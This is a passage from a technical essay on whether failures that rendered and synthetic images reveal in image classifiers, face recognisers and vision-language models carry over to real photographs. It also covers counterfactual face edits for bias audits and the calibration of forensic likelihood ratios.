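Ruiz and colleagues partly address this by searching for whole regions of failures. Starting from a failing head, their program tests its neighbours on a grid, one step up and one step down in each parameter. It adds each failing neighbour to the region and tests that head's neighbours in turn, until it finds no more failures. They varied only two parameters, one for shape and one for texture, because the grid grows rapidly with each added parameter. Only the first of the four recognisers had a failing region there. MobileNet stayed far above the threshold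 throughout, although the researchers had trained it on the same photographs.

A region of failures is more useful than a single failure because no real face exactly matches a rendered one. If all the heads similar to a failing one also fail, a real person with roughly those features is more likely to be affected. But a rendering fault can also produce a region of failures. If the program draws every ear slightly wrong, the recogniser may fail on many similar profiles. The failing heads often had long noses, tucked-in jaws, very pale or very dark skin, or asymmetrical faces. It would be worth testing whether photographs of people with these features also cause failures, which nobody has confirmed yet.

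### Starting from real failures

Real counterparts are easier to find or build for ordinary objects. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Inception-v3, a standard image classifier at the time, on renderings of 30 3D models, mostly of vehicles and other street objects. It correctly named 83% of the renderings that showed objects in ordinary upright views, compared with 77% of the photographs in ImageNet, the collection it had learned from. When the researchers placed the objects at random positions, distances and angles, the median share of correct answers fell to 3.09%. Tilting an object about 8 degrees from a view that the classifier got right could cause an error.

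The 3.09% is partly due to the problem we saw with the heads facing away from the camera. Some of these images show an object from so far away or such an odd angle that people might not recognise it either. But people can easily name many of the misclassified objects, such as a school bus lying on its roof.

Alcorn and colleagues report that the failures "transfer", by which they mostly mean that other classifiers get the same renderings wrong. AlexNet, for example, misclassified 99.9% of the images on which Inception-v3 had been confidently wrong, but it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so the first figure is little evidence of transfer. Every classifier received the same renderings, so agreement between them can't show what would happen with photographs.

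Researchers tested whether failures in photographs also occur in rendered images. They collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified, five for each kind of object, and recreated each one by placing a matching 3D model in the same pose against the same background. The classifier got 98.3% of the copies wrong when the original photograph looked unusual. It got about 45% of them right when the photograph looked like a typical ImageNet picture, so rendering failed to reproduce nearly half of those failures.

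The researchers take the 98.3% as evidence that their renderings are highly realistic, but about 97% of random poses failed anyway, so a rendering of almost any unusual pose would have produced an error, realistic or not. The figure for ordinary photographs is better evidence, because there the rendering had to reproduce whatever detail had caused the classifier's error. Because the comparison starts with failures in photographs, it estimates how many of those a rendered test would find. It doesn't show how many failures found in renderings would also occur in photographs.

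Alcorn and colleagues filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from strange angles. Inception-v3 recognised all four in normal positions but misclassified them in some of the unusual ones. This confirms that such failures occur outside the simulator, but it doesn't show how often a particular failure in a rendering would also occur in a photograph. For another 17 objects, the researchers had photographs of the same product as in the rendering, such as a particular model of car. The classifier's top label was the same for the photograph and the rendering in 71% of 56 matched pairs. That is far above chance with 1,000 possible labels, but in the other 16 pairs, switching to a rendering changed the label.

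*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) tested the same disturbances in simulation and on a physical robot. The simulator had revealed 58 (67%) of the 86 disturbances that made the real robot leave its permitted area, while the other 28 had looked harmless. This simulator had to imitate friction and the robot's movements as well as the camera image, so the share of failures revealed could be higher for a system that only processes images. Still, a rendered test without failures is poor evidence that a system is safe.

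### Rebuilding rendered scenes in a real room

To find out how many rendered failures also occur in photographs, a tester has to start with the renderings. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) did this in *3DB*, using a testing tool they had built around the graphics program Blender. The user supplies 3D objects, backgrounds and a list of changes to try, and the tool renders the combinations and records the classifier's answers. In one case, ResNet-18 recognised an enlarged orange against most backgrounds but not against one brightly lit mountain landscape. A test that varied only the size or only the background could easily have missed this failure.

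The researchers compared renderings with photographs using a fairly accurate 3D model of a studio room and 3D scans of real objects. For each object, they chose five rendered scenes that ResNet-18 had got wrong and five that it had got right. They rebuilt each scene in the room, using a phone app to line up the object with the rendering, and photographed it. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both.

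At least 70% of the rendered failures also occurred in the real room. This follows from the 85% figure because half of the chosen renderings were failures. Let a be the share of rendered failures that were also failures in the photograph, and b the share of rendered successes that were also successes in the photograph. Then (a + b)/2 = 0.85, and since b can't be more than 1, a must be at least 0.70. A photograph was also much more likely to fail if its rendering had failed. The difference in failure rates is a − (1 − b) = a + b − 1, which is 70 percentage points for any a and b that average 0.85.

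This is the best evidence so far that failures in good renderings are usually real, although it comes from one small classifier, one room and a few household objects. The bowl, the mug and the sandal gave more reliable results than metal objects such as the hammer and the drill. The researchers suspect the materials are the cause, because the usual method of scanning an object from photographs can't capture how metal reflects light and tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour. They adjusted the materials by hand, but evidently with mixed success.

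The bowl also shows that a failure can be real but untypical. ResNet-18 recognised a bowl rendered in simple poses on a white background only 17.5% of the time, compared with 84% for the photographs of bowls in ImageNet. Bowls did well in the studio comparison, which suggests that the rendering is not to blame and that the classifier really does struggle with an empty bowl with nothing around it. The photographs in ImageNet probably show bowls on tables, often with food in them.

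### A rendered car and a real one

The most recent test of this kind comes from the car industry. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026) describe ISU-Test, which checks systems that answer questions about pictures of a car's interior. The questions include whether the driver is wearing a seat belt, whether there is a suitcase on the back seat, and whether the child seat faces forwards or backwards. They tested three general vision-language models and two prototypes from BMW.

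ISU-Test renders the car, the driver and the objects, and searches for failures with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps the scenes with the most wrong answers, combines pairs of them and makes random changes, such as unfastening the belt or dimming the light. It also favors scenes that differ from earlier ones. For ISU-Flash, the cheaper of the two prototypes, 61.7% of the scenes had at least one wrong answer, compared with 30.0% of random scenes.

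The team then rebuilt 53 rendered scenes in a real vehicle, chosen at random from those that ISU-Flash had passed and those it had failed. Two men and a woman with the right height and weight played the driver, and a doll played the baby. Three people who had not worked on ISU-Test judged that each photograph showed the same scene as its rendering. ISU-Flash then processed each image three times, and the researchers used its most frequent answer to each question. In 89% of cases, its answers were right for both the rendering and the photograph or wrong for both.

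This sounds like a better result than the 85% in *3DB*, but it says less about failures. Leclerc and colleagues counted one answer per scene, and half of the renderings were failures. Sorokin and colleagues counted answers to 12 questions per scene, and even a failed scene may have only one wrong answer. If all 12 questions applied to every scene, there were 636 pairs of answers, and about 70 of them disagreed. Two invented cases show how differently this can come about:

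| | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong on both images | 0 | 70 |
| Wrong on the rendering only | 40 | 30 |
| Wrong on the photograph only | 30 | 40 |
| Right on both images | 566 | 496 |
| Agreement | 89% | 89% |
| Rendered failures that also occur in the photograph | 0% | 70% |

In case A, every failure that the tester found is an artefact, yet the agreement is as high as in case B. Sorokin and colleagues conclude that failures found in simulation largely carry over to the real car. They may be right, but the agreement rate doesn't establish it. The share in the last row does, and it is the number that testers should report. (An agreement rate is also a poor guide to how often a system fails, a separate problem.)

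There were 70 disagreements in 53 scenes, an average of 1.3 per scene. A scene counts as failed if even one answer is wrong, so the result for a whole scene could change more often than 11% of the time, depending on whether the disagreements are spread out or concentrated in a few difficult scenes.

However, some of the disagreement comes from variation in ISU-Flash's answers rather than from the renderer. When ISU-Flash processed the same image repeatedly, its answers were consistent only a little over 90% of the time. Taking the most frequent of three answers removes only part of this variation.

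For the driver's gender and expression and for a phone in the driver's hand, rendered images and photographs led to different results only 2% of the time. Most disagreements involved luggage on the back seat, which the front seats partly hid, or a black seat belt on a black shirt, which almost disappeared in the rendering. A tester who finds that a system overlooks seat belts on dark clothing should therefore check this in a real car before reporting it.

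Style transfer, which gives one image the colours and textures of another, made the renderings look more like photographs and raised the agreement slightly, by 2.6%. More powerful image generators did not help because they moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera, so the correct answers no longer applied.

A failure that occurs in both images may still have a different cause in each. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) followed up their work on decisive regions in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, which compared real street scenes with copies made by ten image generators rather than by rendering. For all three driving systems they tested, similar outputs were at best a weak sign that the same parts of the image had been decisive. As a check, they also planted a known difference in mechanism, which their method detected and a comparison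 of outputs did not. Adjusting the generators to bring the decisive regions closer together had seemed to help in their earlier study but brought no advantage in this one.

### Why synthetic images can be harder

If most failures found in rendered images also occur in photographs, a system should do about equally well on both when the content is the same. Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) found in *What's in Common?* that vision-language models generally did worse on rendered images. In their test, Common-O, a model has to identify which objects appear in both of two pictures. Of about 10,500 questions, 45% use photographs and 55% use images rendered in Unreal Engine. The best models answered 35% of all questions correctly. The gap between the two kinds of image was small for the weakest models, but they answered only 1% to 5% of questions correctly, which left little room for a gap.

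According to Ross and colleagues, the rendered images are probably harder because of their unusual backgrounds and object sizes, and because they differ in general from the models' training data. A program placed the objects at random on floors of green marble, concrete or aluminium. It also resized them so that they would not overlap, which made a rubber duck as big as a remote control. For the photographs, four of the researchers arranged up to seven objects on a simple background, such as a blanket or a counter, and took the pictures with their phones.

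They see the extra difficulty as an advantage, since a benchmark should be hard and new images are easy to render when models have learned the old ones. But it is a problem for someone who wants to find real failures, because the errors could come from the marble, the size of the duck or the graphics. The comparison can't separate these causes because the two sets of images show different scenes. Rebuilding some of the rendered scenes with real objects would separate them. Rebuilding all 53 scenes for ISU-Test took at most six hours.

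## Can synthetic faces show which attribute causes an error?

Rebuilding a rendered scene with real objects can confirm that a failure is real, but it doesn't show which property of the scene caused it. To find the cause, a tester can make two images that differ in one attribute, give both to the system, and compare the outputs. Let e(x) be 1 if the system gets image x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Over N faces, the average effect of an attribute a is:

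average effect of a = (1/N) Σ [e(xᵢ with a) − e(xᵢ without a)]

A photograph shows a person with only one version of the attribute being tested, so an audit that uses photographs has to compare different people, who also differ in other ways.

Suppose a face detector misses 10% of faces with short hair and 2% of faces with long hair, and gender makes no difference. In an auditor's photographs, 90% of the women and 10% of the men have long hair:

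| Group | Calculation | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% | 2.8% |
| Men | 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 10% | 9.2% |

The auditor finds that the detector's miss rate is 6.4 percentage points higher for men than for women. In an experiment, each virtual person would appear four times, once for each combination of a masculine or feminine face with short or long hair. Changing the face would have no effect, while shortening the hair would raise the miss rate by 8 points. The experiment would also show that the detector misses 10% of short-haired women, compared with 2.8% of women overall.

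An auditor who had recorded hair length could also discover this from the photographs, but among 1,000 women and 1,000 men, only 100 of each would have the hair length less common for their sex.

Comparing each face with itself also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose that adding glasses to 1,000 faces makes the detector miss 30 that it had found and find 10 that it had missed. The miss rate rises by 2 points, with a standard error of 0.6 points, which is clearly significant. If the tester had instead compared 1,000 people with glasses and 1,000 others, with miss rates of 12% and 10%, the standard error would have been 1.4 points and the same difference could easily have been due to chance. Testers should report both counts (30 and 10), because an average effect of zero can hide large effects in opposite directions.

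### Head pose and light in a 3D face model

Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2017), in *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems*, used a renderer to study what happens when a face recogniser's training images lack certain head poses. They rendered 30 virtual people using the Basel Face Model, a statistical model of face shape and colour built from 3D scans of 200 people. They then trained two standard networks (AlexNet and VGG-16) to tell the virtual people apart, and tested the networks on the same people at every yaw from one profile to the other.

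When the training images covered only yaws between −45° and 45°, AlexNet recognised 77.6% of the test images and VGG-16 recognised 85.9%. Both did well within the trained range and much worse outside it. Another experiment compared training AlexNet on all yaws equally with training it on the same number of images concentrated near the front. With the frontal concentration, the overall recognition rate fell only from 99.98% to 99.23%, but the rate at extreme angles dropped significantly. Because the test covered 33 angles, an overall loss of 0.75 points could mean a loss of about 12 points at each full profile and none anywhere else. An average over photographs without pose labels would not have shown the drop at extreme angles.

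Light had much less effect. After training on faces lit from only one side, AlexNet still recognised 95.6% of faces, and VGG-16 93.7%, when the light could come from either side. But Kortylewski and colleagues point out that their renderer leaves out hard shadows and the shadows a face casts on itself, such as the nose's shadow on the cheek, so changing the light altered the image less than moving a real lamp would. They repeated two of the experiments, one on pose and one on light, with studio photographs of 30 people, taken from known angles under known flashes. The patterns were very similar, including AlexNet's success with light from the untrained side, so the missing shadows are less likely to explain the small effect of light. They call this a proof of concept, not evidence that all their findings carry over to photographs.

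*Analyzing and Reducing the Damage of Dataset Bias to Face Recognition*, a follow-up by the same team, names separate control of shape, colour, pose, light and expression as the advantage of a 3D face model over a GAN. The model doesn't include facial hair, objects in front of the face, the inside of the mouth or detailed skin texture, so testers can't use it to check whether beards cause errors. A recogniser trained only on a million images rendered from the model did nearly as well on studio pictures as one trained on photographs (88.9% against 91.2%), but much worse on web photographs (80.1% against 94.1%), where faces vary more in the features the model leaves out.

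A parameter can be controlled exactly and still change more than one attribute. Yaw corresponds to a single attribute, but the shape parameters in such a model are principal components, the directions in which the scanned people varied most, so changing one may widen the nose and the jaw together.

Testers therefore trade control against variety when they choose between rendered and generated faces. With rendered faces, they know what they have changed, but they have few heads and hairstyles to choose from unless artists build more. A generator can produce thousands of varied faces with little effort, including beards, glasses and wrinkles, but nobody sets those features individually, and changing one may change others.

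### A generator with eight settings

In 2019, McDuff and colleagues generated faces with a GAN they had trained on 20,000 celebrity photographs, 2,500 for each gender in four groups that they called Black, South Asian, Northeast Asian and White. The GAN takes one of the eight combinations of group and gender, plus 100 random numbers that determine everything else about the face, and produces an image of 128 by 128 pixels.

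The researchers assigned people to groups by nationality, which they extracted from online biographies. All the photographs in the White group were of Australians, and nearly three quarters of those in the Black group were of South Africans. The researchers had tried to choose countries with fairly uniform populations. But Buolamwini and Gebru found both lighter- and darker-skinned people in South Africa's parliament, so some photographs may have been in the wrong group.

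To check the generator, five online workers looked at 400 generated faces, 50 for each combination. For seven faces (1.75%), most workers saw a different gender from the intended one. The average quality rating was 3.39 on a scale from 0 (no identifiable face) to 5 (indistinguishable from a photograph), with no significant differences between groups. The workers did not judge whether a face belonged to the intended regional group.

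The researchers then sent generated faces to IBM's service and to another commercial one, SightEngine. The error rates in percent were:

| Faces | IBM, detection | IBM, gender | SightEngine, detection | SightEngine, gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 8.05 | 8.26 | 0.13 | 2.84 |
| Black | 16.9 | 9.00 | 0.00 | 3.39 |
| South Asian | 7.63 | 2.13 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Northeast Asian | 3.96 | 20.0 | 0.53 | 5.85 |
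| White | 3.8 | 1.87 | 0.00 | 1.38 |
| Men | 11.3 | 15.8 | 0.21 | 5.14 |
| Women | 2.27 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

McDuff and colleagues write that both services, IBM and SightEngine, failed significantly more often on African and South Asian faces. IBM's face detection results fit that claim, but SightEngine missed none of those faces, and both services made few gender errors on South Asian faces.

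They also suggest that skin tone is a key variable in IBM's misses, because the two groups with the darkest skin had the highest rates. The table can't establish this, because switching the generator from "White" to "Black" changes not only the skin but also face shape, hair and anything else that differed between the two sets of celebrity photographs, possibly including the lighting. The comparison is therefore between groups, as in a photo audit. IBM's service also missed men's faces about five times as often as women's, which skin tone is unlikely to explain.

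The generator may have caused some of the gender errors. The researchers told their reviewers that the workers agreed with the intended gender for 88% of Northeast Asian men, which means six of the seven wrong faces were in that group. Six wrong faces among 100 Northeast Asian men and women is 6%, close to SightEngine's 5.85% error rate for Northeast Asian faces. SightEngine may have classified those six faces the same way the workers did. IBM's error rate for Northeast Asian faces was 20%, so the generator could account for less than a third of its errors there. Both estimates are rough because they depend on six faces.

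### What the reviewers objected to

In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer thought the Bayesian search was "most likely an overkill" for a parameter with only eight possible values. The researchers told another reviewer that the search moves through a continuous eight-dimensional space and that their program converts each point to one of the eight combinations. The objection still stands, because the generator receives only eight different settings. With 400 images, the number each search used, a tester could generate 50 faces for each combination and measure the eight error rates directly.

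The formula for the search raises another question. In each round, it looks for settings that maximise:

L = (1 − α) L_c + α minᵢ ‖Θᵢ − θ‖

L_c is 1 if the classifier fails, θ stands for the settings, and the last term is the distance to the nearest example already found. The researchers report almost 50% more failures than with random sampling, but the caption for that comparison gives α as 1, which would give failures no weight. They may have swapped the two weights in the formula or the caption. Otherwise, the search didn't use the classifier's outputs, so the gain did not come from learning from them.

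The same reviewer asked why the tester needs a GAN when searching the labelled training photographs would give better image quality. The researchers answered that a GAN can supply more images than the original collection and avoids sending pictures of real people to a company. They also ran the search on the photographs, and found gender errors at a 16% higher rate with generated faces. They attribute the difference partly to the search running out of photographs in the regions where the classifier failed. Artefacts in the generated images could also have contributed.

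The reviewer accepted that a GAN can produce more images but doubted that those images are more varied than its training photographs. The lack of variety is a serious limitation here because the photographs of Black women showed only 135 people. A tester can generate 10,000 faces from those photographs and still not learn how a detector treats features that none of the 135 women had.

The paper's editor wrote in the meta-review, which NeurIPS also published, that "bias" covers several problems and that this paper is about selection bias, a mismatch between the people in a dataset and the population. Confounding, as in the hair-length example, is a different problem.

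### Directions in a generator's latent space

To change one attribute of a particular face, a tester can use the fact that a GAN turns a list of numbers, the latent vector z, into an image G(z), and that similar vectors usually give similar faces. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, used this to test a classifier that detects smiles. For each attribute, such as heavy makeup, they took latent vectors for 800 faces with it and 800 without it, and fitted a flat boundary between the two sets. The direction d perpendicular to this boundary is the one in which makeup increases. They then measured the average change in the classifier's smile score f:

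S = average of [f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))]

The smile score changed with several attributes that should be irrelevant to smiling, such as makeup and apparent age, although the mouths looked the same. But adding makeup sometimes also removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. Denton and colleagues attribute this to the celebrity photographs they trained the GAN on, in which these features occur together. A change in the score after adding makeup could therefore be caused by the change in hair instead.

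Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, try to remove such side effects. Suppose the latent space has only two dimensions, femininity increases along (1, 0), and hair length increases along (0.6, 0.8). Moving one step towards longer hair then also makes the face 0.6 steps more feminine. To prevent this, the program removes the part of the hair direction that lies along the gender direction, leaving (0, 0.8). Moving that way lengthens the hair without changing the gender score. In the real latent space, the program does this for every attribute the researchers measured. The correction is only as accurate as the flat boundaries, and it doesn't account for unmeasured attributes.

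Balakrishnan and colleagues call the resulting grids of matched faces "transects". They built and used them in five steps:

1. Generate 5,000 random faces with StyleGAN2 and have people rate their gender, skin tone, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup and smile.
2. Fit a direction for each attribute and correct it for the others.
3. From each of 1,000 starting points, generate eight faces, combining light and dark skin, short and medium-length hair, and male and female appearance.
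4. Have people rate all 8,000 new faces, and treat their answers as the truth about each face, whatever the generator was supposed to produce.
5. Run the classifiers and relate their errors to the ratings.

Together, steps 1 and 4 took 520,000 ratings. At 1.2 cents each, they cost about $6,200, and the workers needed about ten hours.

### Hair length or skin tone?

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers and ran them on the transects and on their own copy of the parliamentary portraits from *Gender Shades*. On the portraits, both classifiers did much worse on darker-skinned women than on any other group, as the commercial services had in 2017. On the transects, the classifiers still made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with short hair than on women with long hair, but skin tone made no consistent difference.

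The researchers attribute the contradiction to hair length in the portraits. Almost none of the lighter-skinned women have short hair, while many of the darker-skinned women do. If a classifier tends to label short-haired people as men, its errors on these portraits will look like a problem with dark skin. A developer would then collect more pictures of darker-skinned women, when the classifier needs more short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin tone.

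To estimate each attribute's effect separately, they fitted a logistic regression to the errors:

log-odds of an error = β₀ + Σ βⱼ xⱼ

Each xⱼ is 1 if the face has attribute j and 0 otherwise. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects, and skin tone had a negligible one. The researchers say that a coefficient βⱼ measures a causal effect only if the model fits the data reasonably well, includes every relevant attribute, and excludes attributes that xⱼ itself influences. For instance, if making a face look female also removes its beard, and the model includes beards, the gender coefficient leaves out the part of the effect that comes from removing the beard.

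The transects violated some of these conditions. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard too, which may be why the classifiers did not make more errors on long-haired men. Making a dark-skinned man look female tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. If the classifiers treat earrings as a sign of a woman, the earrings would have reduced errors on darker-skinned women, and the experiment could have missed a real effect of skin tone.

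Removing unsuitable images may also have weakened the experiment. The researchers excluded faces that looked fake or had an ambiguous gender, skin tone or hair length, which left 5,713 of the 8,000. If they had removed that many at random, only about 7% of the grids would still have had all eight faces. The analysis therefore mostly compares groups of similar faces rather than versions of the same face. A gender classifier is also most likely to fail on faces of ambiguous gender, so removing more of them from one group than from another would change the measured gap.

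I find the hair explanation plausible, but the team ran the transects on two classifiers it had trained, not on the commercial services. Hair length can therefore produce the pattern in *Gender Shades*, but we don't know whether it did so in the products of 2017. Unlike skin tone, hair length is easy to vary on real people. A tester could photograph the same women with their hair down, pinned up and under a short wig.

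### From single faces to pairs

A face recogniser judges whether two images show the same person, but generated faces have no real identity against which to check its answer. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, used people's judgements instead. They changed each of 100 generated faces into six versions, a man and a woman of each of White, Black and East Asian appearance. They then made 16 variations of each of these 600 faces, changing pose, lighting, age or expression. They combined the resulting 10,200 images into 48,000 pairs, of which 12,000 were meant to show the same person.

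Nine people judged each pair on a five-step scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest answers, averaged the other five, and set a cut-off for treating the pair as the same person. Together with the ratings of single images, the judgments came to 555,000 annotations.

All three publicly available recognisers tested had their lowest error rates on White faces. When pose varied, one did much worse on Black women than on the other groups, and when age varied, all three did worst on Black men. Differences between men and women were less consistent. Pose and expression affected the recognisers more than age and lighting did. Two people of the same race and gender were much harder to tell apart than two from different groups, so a test that often pairs people from different groups will make a recogniser look better than it is.

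Counting pairs overstates the evidence about race. All the faces come from 100 starting points, so each group contains only 100 people, and the 80 pairs built around each person are far from independent. The generator may also produce less varied faces for some groups. If it makes Black faces more alike than real ones are, a recogniser will confuse them more often, and the test will record this as racial bias.

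Liang and colleagues partly answer this by reporting that human judgements of similarity did not differ significantly between groups. But people are generally worse at telling apart faces from groups other than their own, and the team could not ensure that its annotators came from different parts of the world. If the annotators overlooked differences between Black faces, their judgements would be a poor check on whether the generator had produced enough variation among those faces. The team also used an existing classifier to label race and gender for its latent directions. Balakrishnan's earlier team had generally avoided this because the classifier's own biases would affect the generated faces.

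Others have since used these images as a controlled test set. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) uses them to test CLIP and interprets the results causally, partly because the attributes were varied independently. That interpretation is reasonable for pose, which the generator controls explicitly, but for race and gender it depends on what else in the image changed with them.

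### What does it mean to change only gender?

In the example at the start of this section, gender had no effect because the experiment held hair length constant. If the tester instead treated hair length as part of how people present their gender, and gave long hair to 90% of the feminine faces and 10% of the masculine ones, the experiment would find a gender effect of 6.4 points, the same as in the photographs. Both results are correct, but a developer can use the first to rule out the face itself as the problem, while a user can learn from the second how differently the detector treats men and women as they usually look.

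*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) defines the ideal comparison image as one in which the sensitive attribute changes and everything it doesn't cause stays the same. To change gender, a tester therefore has to decide which features gender causes. A beard probably counts, but long hair and earrings depend on custom. Race is even harder because no single feature defines it. Changing only skin tone is easy to specify, but the resulting darker-skinned face may not resemble a Black person's.

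Denton and colleagues avoid the problem by changing only visible features such as makeup and beards. They decided not to change gender because a "male" direction in their GAN would contain whatever distinguishes male from female celebrities in the training photographs, and they feared that presenting it as gender would reinforce stereotypes.

Human annotators can't fully certify that nothing else changed, either. They rate only the attributes on a list, which didn't include the earrings. Their scales are also coarse, so a face can become slightly smoother or brighter without moving from one of six skin-tone levels to the next. A neural network may also respond to differences that people don't notice. Annotators' ratings are therefore weaker evidence that an edit went right than that it went wrong.

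The transects also drew criticism in 2020. In VentureBeat's *Researchers propose problematic method of using synthetic faces to test algorithms*, Liz O'Sullivan of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, called turning faces from one race into another "high-tech blackface". O'Sullivan also objected to any effort to make face recognition work better on dark faces, arguing that police would use it disproportionately against people with darker skin. No test design can resolve this second objection, because it is about whether anyone should improve the technology.

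O'Sullivan's other objection is that a GAN trained mainly on White faces may fail to produce features, apart from skin colour, that are more common among Black people, so the results may not apply to real Black people. Balakrishnan and colleagues had noticed that StyleGAN2 tends to produce White faces, and they only partly corrected for this. Even if skin tone alone has little effect on a classifier, their negative result does not rule out that the classifier makes more errors on Black people because of features the transects lacked.

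### Editing photographs with diffusion models

Newer experiments often use a diffusion model to change one attribute in a photograph. This preserves a real person's features and surroundings, which a GAN trained on few Black faces might not reproduce. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* describes using InstructPix2Pix, a model that follows written instructions, to change the apparent sex of a face. The same process works for age or skin colour.

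The edits can still change more than the intended attribute. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) reports that, across 480 pairs of images that differ in the race or gender of the face, the average difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. When asked to name the race and gender in a subset of the images, GPT-4o matched the intended labels 97.9% of the time.

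These figures show that the edits worked and that most of the visible change was in the face, but the rest of the picture also changed, by 0.022. If the figures are averages per pixel and the face fills a tenth of the picture, the total change outside the face is larger than the total change inside it. A tester could paste the original background back in and would then only have to worry about the edges of the face.

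A sham edit would be a useful control for the effects of editing itself. The tester would ask the model to redraw a White man as a White man and count how often the system's output changes. If the output changes in 4% of sham edits and 5% of edits from White to Black, most of the apparent effect of race comes from the editing.

Diffusion models also learn which attributes go together. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) compares two ways of editing celebrity photographs. When instructed to add facial hair to a woman, the baseline method added an artificial-looking beard, while the paper's own method suppressed the edit and kept the original features. When instructed to make a face male, the new method kept long hair but removed makeup, because long-haired men were common enough in the training data but men with makeup were not. The new method followed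 these correlations more closely and produced more plausible images. This behaviour is wrong for an experiment on causes, which needs the rare combinations that the model avoids, such as a man with makeup, to separate the effects of two attributes.

*GANDiff-FR* (2025) combines a GAN, which keeps the person's identity constant, with a diffusion model that sets the attributes. Its 10,000 faces cover five demographic groups, head turns of up to 30° to either side, four lighting directions and five levels of expression. The paper attributes 42% of the remaining bias in face recognition to illumination. This percentage depends on how widely the tester varies each attribute. If heads turned by up to 60° under the same four lights, pose would probably account for more of the same recogniser's errors and illumination for a smaller share.

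## How closely do error rates on synthetic faces match those on real ones?

An experiment with synthetic faces can show that short hair causes misses, but not how often a detector misses faces in practice. Checking whether synthetic faces give the right error rates requires testing the same system on real faces too. Geradts (2026) did this with eight face recognisers in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, generating the synthetic faces from written descriptions instead of rendering them.

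### Five thousand people who don't exist

Zeno Geradts works at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, where examiners compare suspects with people in surveillance images. Few collections of such images have many people from each demographic group, so Geradts generated one:

1. Combine one of 18 ancestry groups (such as West African, Indonesian or Northern European) with a gender and one of five age bands. Add random hair, glasses, build and skin tone, and have an image generator, Z-Image-Turbo or Qwen-Image-2512, make a passport photo from the description.
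2. Have a vision-language model check the photo against the description, and reject it if they don't agree.
3. Remove people whose passport photo is too similar to someone else's. The limit was a similarity of 0.5, as measured by the recogniser ArcFace R50.
4. Use an image-editing model to place each remaining person in 13 everyday scenes, such as a shop or a street at night.
5. Degrade each scene into two CCTV stills, one with a face about 64 pixels wide and one with a face about 32 pixels wide, and simulate video from six kinds of camera.

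This produced 4,991 people, 215,341 images and 689,484 pairs of images. When a pair showed two different people, they had the same ancestry and gender. One of the recognisers, "System C", is a commercial product that forensic laboratories use, and the other seven are open source. For each recogniser and type of image, Geradts chose the threshold that gave a false match rate of 0.1% across all groups combined, then calculated each group's error rates at that threshold.

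### Likelihood ratios and their calibration

A court needs to know how strong the evidence is, which a simple "match" doesn't tell it. Forensic examiners increasingly report a likelihood ratio instead, and *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* describes its adoption in face comparison as widespread. It is defined as:

LR = P(score | same person) / P(score | different people)

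An LR of 1,000 means that the score is 1,000 times as probable when the two images show the same person as when they show different people. It doesn't mean that the odds of guilt are 1,000 to 1, since those also depend on the other evidence.

A recogniser produces only a similarity score, so a laboratory has to learn from pairs with known answers how to convert scores into LRs. This step is called calibration. The usual method is logistic regression, which, as *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) explains, makes the logarithm of the LR a linear function of the score:

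log LR = a + b × score

Geradts used this method and limited the likelihood ratios (LRs) to a range that the data could support. The results can be poor even when the training data are correctly labelled. According to *Bi-Gaussianized calibration*, LRs from logistic regression may be far from perfectly calibrated.

A single calibration for everyone can also be wrong for particular groups. Suppose 10% of same-person pairs get a certain score, in both group A and group B. Different people get that score more often in group A:

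| Pairs used for calibration | Share of different-person pairs with this score | LR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A only | 1.8 in 10,000 | 556 |
| Group B only | 0.2 in 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Both groups equally | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |

With the combined calibration, the court hears a value of 1,000 for a suspect from either group, which is nearly twice the correct value for group A and a fifth of the correct value for group B.

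Geradts measured this error as the "LR shift". For each group's same-person pairs, Geradts took the average log₁₀ LR from the combined calibration and subtracted the average from the group's own calibration. Geradts then subtracted the mean of these differences over all groups. In the example, the differences are +0.26 and −0.70 before this last step, and +0.48 and −0.48 after it. The published shifts therefore compare groups with each other and don't show exactly how wrong any group's LR is. The last step doesn't change the spread between the highest and lowest group, which is 0.95 here, or a factor of nine in the LR.

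The log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr), the usual measure of overall quality, can miss such errors. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (2024) explains that Cllr is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for an uninformative one, and that it penalises misleading LRs more the further they are from 1. Because Cllr averages over all pairs, a system can have a low value even if its LRs are too high for one group and too low for another.

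### Small differences on passport photos, large ones on CCTV

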